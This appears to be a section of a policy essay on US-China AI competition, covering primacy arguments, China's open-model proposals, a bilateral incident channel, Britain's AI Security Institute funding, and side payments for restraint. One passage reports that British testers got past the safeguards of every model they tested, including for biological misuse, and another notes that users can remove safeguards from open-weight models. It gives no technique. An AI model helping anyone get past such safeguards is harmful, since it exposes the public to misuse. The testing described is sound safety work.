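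Trump has also ruled out the leadership that the employees asked for, at least in any form that slows development. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", short for "superintelligence", his preferred term for AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He acknowledged that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

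### Whether American primacy makes others safer

Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using to break into computers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued more broadly in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States must lead because superintelligence would determine military power. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that chip controls could leave only America and its allies with the most powerful models. He thought even a temporary lead might become lasting, because AI can help build better AI.

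The defensive argument is partly right, because better models help defenders find software flaws before attackers do. But an American lead doesn't stop anyone from attacking with a Chinese model, and it protects other countries only if the Americans report the flaws they find.

A lead can also give developers time for caution, but they may use that time to stay ahead instead. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

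Critics warn that a bid for primacy may lead a desperate rival to cut corners or attack, and may unite other countries against the leader. They also doubt that better technology would let the United States control what others do with AI. American forces were far better equipped than the Taliban, but when those forces left Afghanistan in 2021, the Taliban were back in power.

American restraint would not necessarily end the competition, because China has economic reasons to develop AI whatever the United States does. The main disagreement is over how long a lead can last, because a longer lead would allow the leader more time to be careful but also give everyone else more reason to fear it. Since the United States has rejected outside limits on how it would use a lasting lead, other countries have little reason to trust that it would be careful.

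### What China offers

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government suggested basing it in Shanghai. A year later, Xi Jinping told a conference there that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" and offered to help developing countries build their own abilities. At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform.

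These two BRICS proposals differ in whether the supplier can exclude users, as broadcast and cable television do. A country that has downloaded a model with open weights can keep using it even if it quarrels with Beijing. A country that relies on a cloud platform can be cut off by the operator, which exposes it to the kind of pressure the United States can exert through the dollar.

Open models are a collective good, but they spread capability more reliably than safety, because users can remove a model's safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Xi's offer may therefore help a poor country's hospitals and schools more than it improves anyone's safety. It also creates users for Chinese technology, just as the American Action Plan seeks customers for American systems. Developing countries can gain from this competition, because a government with two possible suppliers doesn't have to accept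 the first one's terms.

China regulates AI more strictly at home than the American federal government does. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI services that can influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules protect Chinese users from some harms and the Communist Party's control over information.

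Foreigners benefit less. The 2023 rules cover only systems that developers offer to the public in mainland China, and neither set of rules limits how capable a model may be. Foreign users may still benefit if a developer keeps the safeguards it built for the Chinese market in the version it releases abroad, but CAISI's results for DeepSeek suggest that such safeguards can be weak.

### A group of two

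The United States and China are the obvious candidates for a k-group, since together they had about 90 per cent of the world's AI cluster performance in Segal's figures. If both refrained from building a dangerous system, most other countries would find it hard to build one soon, but if only one refrained, the other could go ahead.

US and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The table shows what officials have said and what they have left open.

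| Subject | What officials have said | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | The next exchange would take place by November | Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, but reports of the summit describe no separate session |
| Incident channel | Each side will alert the other to serious incidents | What counts as an incident |
| Tests before release | Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods | Whether they have done so |
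| Military use | Bessent says humans will be involved in major military decisions | Which decisions count, and how anyone would check |

Whether the promised exchange took place depends on whether a conversation between leaders counts. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the leaders did talk about AI. Trump said afterwards that both favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" but that they hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's Czech-language report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The leaders' conversation is some progress, but far short of specialists comparing test results.

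VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the military understanding. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would still approve each attack, but the approval might mean little.

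The incident channel is cheap to run, but using it honestly may harm the sender. Suppose an alert benefits the country that receives it by 10 and harms the sender by 4 through embarrassment and lost secrecy. If two countries each send one alert a year, each has a net gain of 6. A government that hides its own incidents gains 10 a year for as long as the other keeps sending alerts. The other government may never notice, because it can't tell a hidden incident from a year without one. The channel is therefore likely to work best for incidents that the other side would discover anyway, such as an attack that crosses the border.

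Restraint would require much more from both countries. The United States would have to slow down somewhat, and China would have to accept staying behind or get something in return. Neither has offered to do this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new chip rules two days before the leaders met.

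### Why Britain pays for tests

The British government has spent far more than the American government on a public institute for testing AI, although Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's. Olson's theory suggests instead that the largest member of a group will pay for a collective good and the smaller ones will free-ride. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023 with an initial £100 million, and the institute reports an annual budget of £66 million. For 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American counterpart.

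The British institute gives away much of what it produces. In May 2024 it released Inspect, a free program for running tests on AI models, and the evaluation group METR has since moved its measurements to it. In December 2025 the institute reported that it had got past the safeguards of every system it had tested, although this was getting harder. For one kind of biological misuse, its experts took 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past those of another model released six months later.

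Britain can pay for testing tools that everyone uses and still gain, because the tools are cheap compared with their value. A set of tests might cost 20 and be worth 1,000 to the world, with each country's gain proportional to its output. Britain produces about 3 per cent of the world's output, so it would gain 30 and come out 10 ahead even if it paid for everything. The United States would gain about 260 and could pay much more easily, but if it doesn't, Britain is still better off buying the tests than going without them. If the tests cost 100, Britain would lose money by buying them alone.

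The member that pays therefore need not be the largest, especially if the good is a best-shot one, which depends on the single best contribution. A small country's extra dollar does little for a good that depends on total spending, but a well-made test is equally useful whether Britain or the United States develops it.

Britain also gets benefits that it doesn't share. Its officials learn about models they may have to regulate or defend against, and its expertise gives it a voice in discussions among much larger countries. Google DeepMind is based in London, so some of the people the institute needs already live nearby.

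The institute still depends on foreign firms for access to models. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. OpenAI said in September 2025 that British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. The firms get skilled testing for free, which gives them a good reason to keep cooperating. But the access is voluntary, and if a firm or the American government withdraws it, Britain can't compel testing or block a release.

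### Paying others to be careful

A leader that wants restraint from others could offer them something in return. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies form a coalition whose members would regulate AI for safety, keep dangerous systems from spreading and share AI's benefits. These benefits could include money, supervised access to powerful models, defences against cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a say in how the leader tests its systems.

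Such a trade can leave both sides better off. Suppose a country's own risky AI programme is worth 30 to it, and stopping the programme is worth 50 to the leader. Access to the leader's model is worth 40 to that country, and granting it leaves the leader 10 worse off. If the country stops in return for access, it gains a net 10 and the leader gains a net 40.

The leader can withdraw supervised access if the other country cheats, which makes it a convenient form of compensation for the leader to offer. The other country might refuse it for the same reason. Before the deal, that country could fall back on its own programme, worth 30. Once it has closed the programme and its engineers have left, it may have no alternative, and the leader can then charge up to 40 for the access it promised for free. In Clayton and colleagues' terms, closing the programme lowers the country's own V°.

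One remedy is to proceed in small steps, with the country first halting its programme and dismantling it only after the leader has kept its promises for some time. A treaty might also help, as might a deposit that the leader forfeits if it breaks the deal. But none of these would work against a leader so far ahead that no penalty could hurt it, which is the situation the other country fears most.

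Side payments can also reward bad behaviour, as in Eichengreen's devaluation game. A country that expects payment for stopping a dangerous programme has a reason to start one, or threaten to. An offer large enough to satisfy China might also have to include some control over the strongest American models. That would transfer power as well as benefits, so a president who wants to preserve American leadership is unlikely to agree.

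Washington could try the idea on a small scale through the H200 licences, by allowing more chip sales to Chinese developers that admit outside evaluators or publish their safety tests. So far it has publicly tied the licences to national security and a share of the revenue. The low Chinese demand that Bessent described suggests the offer may already be worth less than before.
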